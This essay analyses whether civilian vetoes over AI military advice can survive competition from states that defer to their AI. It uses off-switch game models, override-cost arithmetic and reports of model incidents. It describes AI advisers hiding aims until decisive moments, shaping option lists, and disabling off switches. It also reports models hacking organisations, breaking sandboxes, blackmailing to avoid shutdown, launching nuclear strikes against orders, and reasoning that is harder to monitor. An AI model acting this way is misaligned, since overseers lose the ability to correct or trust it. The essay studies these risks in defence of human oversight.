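# Can civilian vetoes over AI military advice survive competition with states that defer to their AI?

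## Civilian control, AI advisers and the argument in five steps

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected politicians, and the officials they appoint, decide whether and how a state uses force, while officers advise them and carry out their decisions. Most governments work this way, and democracies depend on it. In the United States, the president and the civilian secretary of defense give the orders, Congress declares war and funds the military, and the courts can find an order unlawful. Officers must give their superiors frank advice and obey any lawful order, including one they think foolish.

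Civilian leaders therefore hold a veto over military advice. A veto, or override, is a leader's decision to reject or change a course of action that the military adviser recommends. "Course of action" is the military's term for a worked-out plan that a staff puts to a commander or leader for decision. The adviser has traditionally been a general or admiral with a staff. If the adviser is instead an AI that usually judges better than the leader, a veto may lose a battle or worsen a crisis, and a rival state whose leaders always follow their own AI would seem to gain an advantage. But if this competitive pressure eroded the veto, the state would lose a safeguard against an AI whose aims differ from those of the people it advises.

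Civilian authority here covers decisions about strategy and operations, such as whether to open a second front, blockade a port or accept a ceasefire. Whether a human must approve each shot from an autonomous weapon is a separate debate.

### Why civilians have the last word

The classic account of civilian control is *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He wanted a military strong enough to defend the state and obedient enough not to threaten it, and proposed a division of labour called "objective control". *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks, 2020) explains that civilians decide when to use force and to what end, officers plan and run the operations, and neither side interferes in the other's work. In Huntington's model, officers with a protected sphere become experts in the "management of violence" and keep away from politics, so their professionalism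 makes them obedient. American officers still learn this model. A journalist summarised it as "Civilians tell us where they want to go but leave the driving to us", a line quoted by Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn, two scholars of civil-military relations, in a 2021 article that the National Defense University reprints for a course for senior leaders.

Nobody can say where political decisions end and military execution begins. Brooks opens with the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, in which General Stanley McChrystal pressed President Obama for a large new commitment of troops. McChrystal later said that a "technician" needed those troops to reach the operational objectives, which Brooks takes as a sign of how narrowly officers learn to see their job under the model. How many troops to send was both a military question and the main political question of the war.

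Under Huntington's scheme, civilians would have little reason to veto an operational plan, whoever wrote it. An AI that took over the planning might inherit the officers' autonomy. But in Huntington's account, that autonomy was safe because officers acquire a professional ethos over a career, and there is no obvious reason to expect an AI to have one.

Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies, thinks the division of labour rarely happens and works badly when it does. Cohen (2002), in *Supreme Command in the 21st Century*, calls it the "normal theory" and contrasts it with the practice of successful wartime leaders such as Lincoln, Clemenceau and Churchill, who constantly questioned and harassed their generals, even about details that looked purely technical. Cohen calls this the "unequal dialogue", a private argument in which officers may disagree as bluntly as they like but civilians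 have the last word. On this reading, the failures came from too little civilian interference. President Lyndon Johnson and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara picked bombing targets in North Vietnam but never questioned the assumptions behind the army's search-and-destroy operations.

Cohen gives three reasons why civilians must probe like this. The first is that war is political even in its details. Churchill had to decide whether transatlantic convoys should sail two knots faster, because the answer determined which ships would bear more risk when Britain's survival depended on their cargoes. This reason remains however capable an AI adviser becomes, since somebody still has to choose which risks to accept. The second is that professionals disagree, as Foch and Pétain did over defensive doctrine in the First World War, so Clemenceau had to arbitrate. The third is that peacetime militaries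 promote people who turn out to be unfit for wartime command, and politicians can identify them only by intense questioning. The second and third reasons weaken if the AI really does have better judgment than the generals, though a leader would still need some way to learn that it does.

In Cohen's account, these leaders questioned their generals constantly but rarely overruled them. The veto had most of its effect without being used, because generals who knew that the leader could refuse had to defend their plans.

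Feaver's own theory treats civilians as a principal, who delegates a task, and the military as an agent, who performs it. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, officers in this theory may "work", meaning do what the civilians want, or "shirk", which includes foot-dragging and hostile leaks as well as open disobedience. Their choice depends on how likely civilians are to notice and punish shirking. The more effort monitoring takes, the less of it civilians do. An AI adviser would complicate both monitoring and punishment, because checking a better analyst's reasoning takes a lot of effort and it is unclear what punishing an AI would mean.

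A veto protects what Feaver calls civilians' "right to be wrong." Feaver and Kohn write that civilians hold authority because the Constitution and the laws give it to them and because voters can remove them, not because they are wiser. *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter in War on the Rocks by eight former US defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, states that civilians may insist on a policy that hindsight shows to be a mistake, even if others warned them beforehand, and that they must take responsibility for the consequences.

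A better adviser therefore doesn't change the principle of civilian control. Civilians' right to decide never rested on their knowing more than the generals, and an AI that knows more than everybody is a more extreme case of the same situation. But it might change how risky it is to use that right, which can be very risky even with human advisers. In *The Right to Be Right*, Feaver (2011) reconstructed President George W. Bush's decision in late 2006 to send more troops to Iraq, the "surge", against the recommendation of key commanders. Bush had the authority to overrule them, but Feaver argues that doing so bluntly might have set off a revolt of the generals and destroyed the domestic support on which the surge depended. In *Right or Wrong?*, which looks back over thirty years, Feaver (2025) calls the right to be wrong the principal norm for democracies and adds that it strains military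 professionalism.

### Formal authority, real authority and deference

If using a right puts its holder at a disadvantage, the right may survive on paper after it has stopped mattering. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave the standard terms for this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the legal right to decide, while real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever holds the right. A boss can always overrule a subordinate but will hold back if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart.

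Their model makes the point exact. A principal and an agent must pick one project out of several, some of them harmful, and at the start neither knows which is which. By spending effort, the principal learns the payoffs with probability *E*, and the agent learns them with probability *e*. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to the principal. The agent's favourite is worth only α*B* to the principal on average, where α measures how well their interests line up and lies between 0 and 1. A principal who keeps the final say can expect

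*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − (cost of the principal's effort).

The first term covers cases in which the principal knows enough to choose. The second covers those in which only the agent knows, and the principal approves whatever the agent proposes for fear of picking something worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a leader works out the best plan unaided half the time and the staff finds one 60 percent of the time. The staff then in effect makes 30 percent of the decisions. If an AI raises the staff's figure to 95 percent while more complex questions reduce the leader's to 10 percent, the adviser's share rises to about 86 percent, even though the leader's legal authority has not changed. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency, both common in war, also increase the agent's real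 authority.

In the model, the main benefit of handing over the formal right as well is that subordinates work harder when nobody can overrule them. An AI presumably needs no such encouragement, so in this model a leader has little reason to sign the veto away but strong reason to leave it unused. The model is limited, however, because Aghion and Tirole assume that α is above zero, which means the agent's favourite project benefits the principal on average. That is reasonable for a division manager, but it rules out an adviser whose favourite plan would ruin the leader, which is the case that makes the veto worth keeping.

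Deference means setting aside one's own judgment and following another's, even where one would have decided otherwise. A leader who approves the AI's plan while still thinking it wrong has deferred, but one who questions the plan, is persuaded and then approves it has not. Approval therefore does not always mean that real authority has moved to the AI. Full deference is a standing policy of following the AI's advice in every case.

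This makes the erosion of a veto hard to observe. A count of vetoes would not distinguish Cohen's war leaders, who seldom overruled their generals, from leaders who rubber-stamp everything. They differ in whether they could have made an informed decision to refuse, which official records seldom show.

### What military AI does in late 2026

Armed forces already take advice from AI systems, usually called decision-support systems, but on narrower questions than the ones at issue here. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a typical use. Analysts ask the system to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An officer picks a target and asks for options, and the system drafts courses of action that match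 aircraft to munitions. If the target starts to move, the officer asks again, and the system offers a plan that uses only aircraft already in the air, with a warning that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer then decide.

The best-known example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds and which grew out of a project that began in 2017. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), it combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface where users identify targets, weigh responses and track results, and its use is spreading to logistics, modelling and simulation. Harper (2026) reported in September, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that more than 100,000 personnel use it. In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves. According to Terrill (2026),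 in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, the system processes about six million pages of text a day, and defense officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

General-purpose language models now do part of this work. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model inside Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, a tempo they put at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The other big use is summarising. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, one tool picked out and condensed the State Department cables that affected the command's mission. Another gave the commander a digest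 of the past day in about 15 seconds, a job that an official said used to occupy four to five people for hours (The Vanguard USA, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, 2026).

A human still authorises the use of force when these systems are used. Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt that this gives the human much control, because such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The officer chooses from a list that the software has already drawn up and ranked. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover these systems, on the presumption that software which only advises leaves human judgment intact. This arrangement fits Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, since the officer holds the formal right to decide but much of the control lies with the software.

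The argument about vetoes assumes an AI adviser whose judgment on the large questions (how to fight a campaign, when a threat will make an opponent back down and when it will provoke one) is usually better than that of the leader and the leader's generals. The published descriptions of Maven don't show such a system. In these accounts, its users are mostly analysts, targeting staff and commanders who put bounded questions to it. The step from Maven to such an adviser may still be short. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release, so gains in general ability should reach military staffs quickly. They also note that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects, so it may not meet the 30-day rule in practice.

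### Echevarria's warning

The closest published work to this argument, *The New Unequal Dialogue* (Echevarria, 2020), predates these systems. It borrows Cohen's phrase and asks how the dialogue changes when officers bring much better analysis. The argument starts from the fact that military advice has always been opinion, perhaps informed by experience but open to dispute. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that stabilising Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed the estimate as "wildly off the mark", which they could do because it rested on one man's experience.

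Analytics would move such estimates closer to fact. In Echevarria's view, they only need to beat human judgment consistently, not be flawless, just as the figures West Point's football team uses for fourth-down decisions are meant to do. A politician who then contradicts the advice has little to gain and could lose their career if the war goes badly; Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz eventually lost their posts. Americans also tend to esteem their officers far more than their politicians. So civilians tacitly defer. By law, policy "remains entitled to override" military judgment, Echevarria writes, but it "is unwilling to risk doing so."

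Echevarria doubts that civilians could restore the balance with the military by buying their own analytics. Each side would try to outdo the other, the supplier with the best record of predictions would prevail, and a third party would have joined the conversation between civilians and officers. Echevarria also imagines the military censuring commanders who ignored the official analytics and relieving others who failed to see when they should have ignored them. This suggests that the staff could lose the habit of overruling the machine before a plan ever reached a president.

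The article is speculative, as Echevarria says at the start. He also concedes that some research finds Shinseki was wrong too, which makes the main example weaker than it looks. Good analytics might have shown that both the general and the civilians were wrong, and a leader who saw this would have learned to trust the software over both.

Echevarria's omissions are more important. The article concerns officers who use narrow AI as a tool, and it treats AI that surpasses humans as a distant prospect. The adviser is still a person, with an oath and a career, whom a leader can question or dismiss. The article does not consider an AI with aims of its own or competition with foreign rivals. All the pressure on its politicians comes from their own generals and voters.

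### The five steps

Adding a rival state and an AI with aims of its own gives the full argument:

1. On ordinary decisions, overriding a better adviser loses more than it gains.
2. People see the losses and blame the leader for them, while nobody sees the disasters that a veto averted.
3. A rival that defers to its own AI escapes such losses, so they become a relative disadvantage for the state whose leaders still override.
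4. Leaders therefore narrow the veto to fewer decisions, rush it, or drop it.
5. Nothing then stops a misaligned adviser, meaning an AI that pursues aims other than those of the people it advises, perhaps without showing it.

Step 1 is true only if the AI is better on average and leaders are also bad at spotting its mistakes. If an adviser is right nine times in ten, a leader who could identify the one mistake would gain from every veto. The step also covers only ordinary decisions, the recurring choices where people agree on the goal and soon learn the result. It doesn't cover whether to start a war or use a nuclear weapon, so leaders could follow the AI on ordinary decisions and decide on war and nuclear weapons themselves.

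Leaders already face the kind of blame described in step 2. Feaver and Kohn describe how civilians hear the phrase "best military advice" as a thinly veiled threat. To them, "best" implies that only one option is respectable, and if the leader rejects it and the advice leaks, critics can quote it against the leader. An AI's recommendation, with a date and a probability of success attached, would be even more useful to those critics.

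The rival in step 3 is less essential than it first appears. Echevarria's politicians give way without one, so the veto might erode even in a world with no military competition. But a rival makes it harder for a state to choose to tolerate the losses. Without one, a democracy could decide to accept some avoidable failures to keep elected people in charge, much as it accepts the delays of courts and legislatures. That choice is harder to defend if another state refuses to accept such failures and the consequences may include losing a war. This pressure depends on leaders believing that the rival defers to its AI, whether or not it does.

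Step 4 can happen without anyone repealing the leader's formal authority. The leader could let whole categories of decision go through without review, get the plan ten minutes before the deadline, or sign whatever arrives.

The word "nothing" makes step 5 too strong, because states have defences against a misaligned adviser other than a leader's refusal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who list misalignment, as distinct from mere mistakes, among the ways that decision-support systems can fail, want stress tests in simulated combat, readable records of each system's reasoning and a named person who answers for each engagement. If such measures worked well enough, losing the veto would matter less. But a test or monitor can only raise a warning. Someone with authority must then reject advice that looks good and comes from a source that has usually been right, perhaps in the middle of a war.

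## What a veto can catch: mistaken advice and misaligned advice

A leader who rejects an AI's advice may be guarding against mistaken advice or misaligned advice. Mistaken advice serves the leader's aims but rests on an error, such as an out-of-date satellite picture or a misjudged opponent. Misaligned advice comes from an adviser that pursues its own aims. It may contain no error, in which case the plan would work but produce a result the leader does not want.

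A veto helps against mistaken advice only if the leader rejects bad plans more often than good ones, and by a wide enough margin to make up for the good plans lost. If the AI is misaligned, the leader must recognize a bad plan that the AI may have designed to look good.

### The cost of stopping mistakes

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are sound and 5 are mistaken. The leader vetoes 10 percent of the sound ones and 40 percent of the mistaken ones. This shows some skill, since a mistaken plan is four times as likely as a sound one to be vetoed. Even so, the leader vetoes 9.5 sound plans (10 percent of 95) and only 2 mistaken ones (40 percent of 5). If losing a sound plan does as much harm as stopping a mistaken one prevents, the net loss is equivalent to losing 7.5 sound plans for every 100 recommendations. This net loss is the override cost, which is the expected loss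 from vetoing sound advice minus the gain from stopping mistaken advice.

The leader loses because the AI makes so few mistakes. If the same leader had an adviser that was wrong 25 times in 100, the vetoes would block 7.5 sound plans and 10 bad ones, a net gain of 2.5. The gains and losses would be equal at 20 mistakes in 100. So when an adviser improves from 75 to 95 percent accuracy, the veto goes from useful to harmful, even though the leader's judgment hasn't changed.

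Better detection alone wouldn't make the veto break even, because a leader who caught all 5 mistakes would still lose 9.5 sound plans. With 19 sound recommendations for every mistaken one, the leader has to be 19 times as likely to veto a mistaken plan as a sound one to break even. A leader who catches 40 percent of mistakes can therefore reject no more than about 2 percent of sound advice. Experiments on human overrides can test how close people come to these figures.

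The example also treats all losses as equal, but mistakes in war can do far more damage than missed opportunities. At these rates, the veto breaks even if a mistaken plan does 4.75 times as much damage as the loss of a sound one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Petrov reported a false alarm instead of passing the warning up as procedure required. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. One refusal like that could prevent more damage than the loss of many sound plans would cause, though wrongly dismissing a real attack would also have been very harmful.

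But a 40 percent catch rate may be optimistic. As an AI improves, it presumably stops making the obvious errors first, so the remaining errors will be harder for a leader to see.

### Adding rare malign advice

Now let 1 recommendation in 10,000 be malign, meaning that a misaligned adviser uses it to pursue its own aims at the state's expense, and let the leader veto 1 in 5 of those. Over 10,000 recommendations, the ordinary override cost comes to 750 plans (7.5 for each 100). In return, the leader has a one-in-five chance of stopping the single malign plan. The veto pays only if a fifth of the harm from that plan exceeds 750 ordinary losses, so the harm itself must exceed 3,750 ordinary losses. In general:

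harm needed = override cost per recommendation ÷ (malign share of all advice × chance of catching it)

Here that is 0.075 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.2) = 3,750.

Whether this is a high bar depends on how bad an ordinary loss is. A lost war is surely worse than 3,750 convoys arriving a day late. But if an ordinary loss is a battalion, 3,750 of them is more than most armies have, and only something close to national destruction would justify the veto.

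The leader would hardly ever see a veto stop malign advice. On average, 10,000 recommendations lead to 950 vetoes of sound advice, 200 of mistaken advice and 0.2 of malign advice, so about 1 veto in 5,750 stops a malign plan. A leader who made ten decisions a day would need nearly 14 years to issue that many vetoes, and 4,750 of them would block sound plans.

If the adviser disguises malign plans better, so that the leader vetoes only 1 in 50 of them, the harm needed rises tenfold, to 37,500 ordinary losses. Only 1 in 57,500 vetoes then stops a malign plan.

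A catch rate of 1 in 50 is also lower than the rate at which this leader vetoes sound advice, which means the adviser's malign plans look better than its honest ones. Against this adviser, a leader who refused one plan in ten at random would do better than one who used judgment. Random refusal would lose slightly more on ordinary decisions (9 plans per 100 instead of 7.5), but it would stop 1 malign plan in 10, so it would be worthwhile once the harm from a malign plan exceeded 9,000 ordinary losses. Nobody should run a war this way, but the comparison shows that a leader's skill at spotting honest mistakes may not help against disguised advice, and could even make things worse.

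Nobody knows how often a military AI would give malign advice. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 were malign, the original threshold of 3,750 would fall to 375. If none were, the veto would be a pure loss in this example. Keeping the veto is therefore like buying insurance without knowing how likely the harm is. Using it on only a few very dangerous decisions would reduce what the state gives up for that protection.

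### The off-switch game

A well-designed AI might itself prefer that the leader keep the veto. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a game between a robot and a human to work out when it would. The robot can carry out an action it is considering at once, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is, because people cannot write down everything they care about.

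Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to allow an override. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 6. The robot gains 4 by waiting, even though it expected its action to be good, because the human's refusal gives it information about its own goal. More generally, if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worth less on average than acting at once, because the human's veto replaces every negative value with zero.

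The gain disappears if the robot is certain, because it then learns nothing from the human's decision. It can also disappear if the human errs. The leader from the earlier example vetoes 10 percent of good actions and 40 percent of bad ones. With this leader in the game, a robot that is 60 percent sure its action is good should still wait, since waiting is worth 3 and acting is worth 2. But a robot that is 95 percent sure gets 9 by acting and only 8.25 by waiting. The difference of 0.75 is the override cost again, with 10 at stake on each plan. The robot should wait for this leader only if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that it is wrong. So an entirely loyal AI with an accurate view of its leader's judgment could conclude that the veto did the leader more harm than good.

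Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler would have little idea whether something had gone wrong, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, they derive the gain from waiting exactly:

gain = σ² × (the human's responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrides the robot)

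Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures how unsure it is. The human's responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. A confident adviser (small σ²) and a plan it expects to succeed (large μ) each make the gain more likely to be negative.

Later work has made the result more general but no more reassuring. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot that leaves the switch alone must be uncertain.

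*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) is the version closest to a war room, in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. A rational AI always leaves the decision to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one, and it may disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. An AI military adviser that reads every sensor feed and intelligence report would usually know more than the leader.

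Designers can't solve this just by making the AI doubt itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful to its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A campaign plan involves many choices, so a state with a dangerous rival would be tempted to build a more confident adviser.

The game fits misaligned advice less well, because its robot wants whatever the human wants and is only unsure what that is. For an AI with settled aims of its own, a veto is an obstacle and carries no useful information. The paper's model of human error also favors the veto, because it assumes that people mostly go wrong on unimportant decisions. If misaligned advice is disguised, the leader might judge most of the small decisions well and get the disastrous one wrong.

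### Why a good record is weak evidence

Leaders will probably decide how far to trust an AI by looking at its results. Philosophers call the reasoning behind this the track-record argument. According to this argument, which Lange (2025) sets out in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, if an authority reliably does better than you, you should replace your judgment with the authority's, because adding your own will only make you less accurate. Full deference means doing this for every decision.

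The argument has some force against mistakes. An adviser that was wrong 5 percent of the time would have less than a 1 percent chance of making 100 recommendations without an error, so a clean run of 100 is strong evidence that an adviser errs less often than that. But an adviser that would behave well until the stakes were decisive, and only then pursue its own aims, would be as likely to produce a clean run as an honest adviser of equal ability, so the run can't help a leader tell which of the two they have.

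A good record can even slightly raise the chance that the AI is this kind of adviser. Suppose that before a war the leader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is able and honest, a 49 percent chance that it is error-prone, and a 1 percent chance that it is able but waiting for the right moment to mislead. A long clean record nearly rules out the error-prone adviser. Only the two able advisers are left, so the chance that the AI is waiting to mislead rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

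The record is still some evidence that the AI isn't a misaligned adviser that is impatient or clumsy, or one whose aims would affect ordinary decisions, and these kinds may well be more common. But it's weak evidence about decisive moments, whatever the adviser's aims, because an AI might have made thousands of good recommendations about convoys and air patrols without ever advising on a decision that could end the war.

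Lange rejects the track-record argument as a general rule and proposes that people defer to a reliable AI by default, with exceptions. They should hold back if the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved itself, if it shows bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have reasons that the AI probably didn't consider. A decision on which a war depends would usually fall under the first exception, but the leader has to notice this, and Lange thinks AI makes that hard. Human experts may hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their expertise, while an AI may give no such sign. People may also assume that a system with such good results has already considered their objections.

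### How malign advice might arrive

A veto works best against a single plan that is openly harmful, such as an unprovoked nuclear strike. The leader doesn't need to out-think the AI to reject it, and would surely catch far more than 1 in 5 such plans. AI models have produced such plans in simulations. Fujimoto and Benz describe one study in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. A veto would have stopped the harmful choices in the first study if the models had only been advising. But it can't stop a system that is able to launch without permission, and a capable adviser with hidden aims would have little reason to suggest a plan that is so obviously harmful.

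A veto works much less well against a long series of steps that look harmless one by one. An AI might make 50 recommendations over two years, about bases, stockpiles and who controls which systems, that together leave the state unable to back out of a war. Each has a good military reason behind it, and the leader judges them one at a time. A leader who vetoes 10 percent of sound advice would refuse about five of them, for reasons unrelated to the combined harm, and the other 45 would go ahead.

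Fujimoto and Benz worry about a similar problem that could arise without a scheming adviser. In their scenario, militaries hand one task after another to faster and cheaper machines until operations are too complex for people to oversee. They warn that a state may not notice it is losing control until it has lost it, and suggest that researchers track the loss with the statistical methods used for long-run trends. A periodic review of where all the approved plans are leading would be a better check than a veto on each plan, although the reviewers would need information that didn't come only from the AI.

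The veto is least effective when the adviser shapes the list of options. If the adviser offers three courses of action that all suit its aims, a leader can compare them carefully, pick the best, see no reason to refuse anything, and still serve those aims. In the numerical example, the catch rate in this case is zero, so the veto would not be worthwhile however much harm the advice could cause.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways pointed out that targeting software already ranks the options before an officer sees them. Such software can leave out a good option even if it isn't misaligned. Lange makes the more general point that AI systems can shape what their users see without the users noticing. A leader can always reject the whole list, but needs some reason to think a better option is missing. The leader can question the staff, as the war leaders Eliot Cohen wrote about did, but may learn nothing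 new if the staff rely on the same AI.

### Deterrence and delay

The numerical example counts only the malign plans that a leader stops. A veto might also discourage a misaligned adviser from proposing such plans, much as the prospect of refusal disciplined the generals in Cohen's account.

Deterrence could matter far more than detection. Suppose the AI would recommend 2 malign plans in 10,000 without a veto, and the prospect of a veto cuts this to 1. The veto then prevents one malign plan by deterrence and, on average, a fifth of another by detection, so it is worthwhile if the harm from a malign plan exceeds 625 ordinary losses (750 ÷ 1.2), compared with 3,750 for detection alone. Even if the leader catches just 1 in 50 of the remaining malign plans, the threshold rises only to about 735.

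If only the risk of discovery deters a misaligned adviser, then at a catch rate of 1 in 5, trying to mislead the leader stops being worthwhile once the adviser would lose more than four times as much from discovery as it would gain from success. At 1 in 50, it would have to lose more than 49 times as much. A veto alone wouldn't reveal the attempt, because this leader rejects 950 sound plans in every 10,000 and one more rejection would look like an ordinary disagreement. For the veto to deter much, somebody would have to investigate why the AI recommended the plan, and be able to replace the AI if they didn't like the answer.

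The case for delay seems stronger insofar as delay requires less of the leader. An adviser that needs approval can propose only plans with a respectable justification, and it may have to wait a long time for one that also serves its own aims. Meanwhile, an inspector may find evidence of those aims, or the military may switch to a new model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a few months' delay could be enough for the adviser to be replaced. This doesn't help if the replacement has the same aims. Neither deterrence nor delay would last long if leaders approved everything, because the adviser would have no reason to expect a refusal.

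### How far people can trust or check a model's aims

Nobody has measured how often military AI gives malign advice. The best available evidence concerns general-purpose models, some of which militaries already use.

These models sometimes act against their instructions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents that came to light between July and September 2026. An OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Google disclosed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a security test. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents of this kind had made the company less certain.

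None of these models was advising a government, and breaking into a company during a test is very different from misleading a president over a long period. The incidents are evidence that developers can't yet make models reliably stay within limits, but they are weaker evidence about whether any model is hiding a long-term aim.

Training can reduce bad behaviour, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which an AI can, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. When they trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons. A much smaller set of conversations,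 in which the AI advised people about their own dilemmas, produced the same improvement, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader audit.

Training directly on cases like the test improved the test scores without reducing misalignment on separate audits, which left the researchers less able to detect a problem that was still there. A defence ministry could make the same mistake by training its AI adviser on its own war games until the adviser passed them. Kutasov and colleagues are encouraged by the methods that worked better, but they accept that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

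*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic project from May 2026, found that models trained on the same examples can develop different values. The models read documents explaining their intended values before being trained on examples of behaviour. In a demonstration described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, two models learned the same cheese preferences, but one had read that the preferences reflected pro-American values and the other that they reflected affordability. The first then took pro-American positions on policy, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion. Someone who had only discussed cheese with them would have had little chance of predicting this difference.

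The method also cut harmful behaviour in shutdown scenarios from 54 to 7 percent in one model and from 68 to 5 percent in another, although the researchers haven't tested whether the effect persists under heavier training.

By December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was fairly pessimistic overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also expects that reading a model's written reasoning will become a less useful check. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters for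 a leader's veto because a sceptical leader would first ask to see the adviser's written explanation.

Test results have also become harder to interpret. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which it could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

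In 43 percent of audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools linked a choice Mythos 5.2 made to its internal recognition that it was being tested, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, it is hard to know how far to trust the model's good test record. War games would have the same weakness as a test of an AI military adviser if it could tell them from real war.

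Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) separates misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. An adviser that behaved well until a war depended on its advice would be an example of the second kind. Anthropic considers severe, undiscovered misalignment of the first kind very unlikely and expects little harm from the second, but admits that the second may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he describes such assessments as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes".

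Looking inside the model would in principle avoid the problem of a misleading record. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in very large models, and estimated that about 90 percent of those in one mid-sized model have a single main function. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important advance but doubts that it means interpretability is close to solved. Researchers could know what each part does and still not know what the whole system would do in a crisis. In December 2025 Smith explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to more practical checks.

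Fujimoto and Benz compare this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could tell a banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They know of no comparable way to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that led to catastrophic escalation. They imagine a nuclear command system that appears to recommend restraint while its actual reasoning moves towards a first strike, a case that no existing inspection could reliably rule out.

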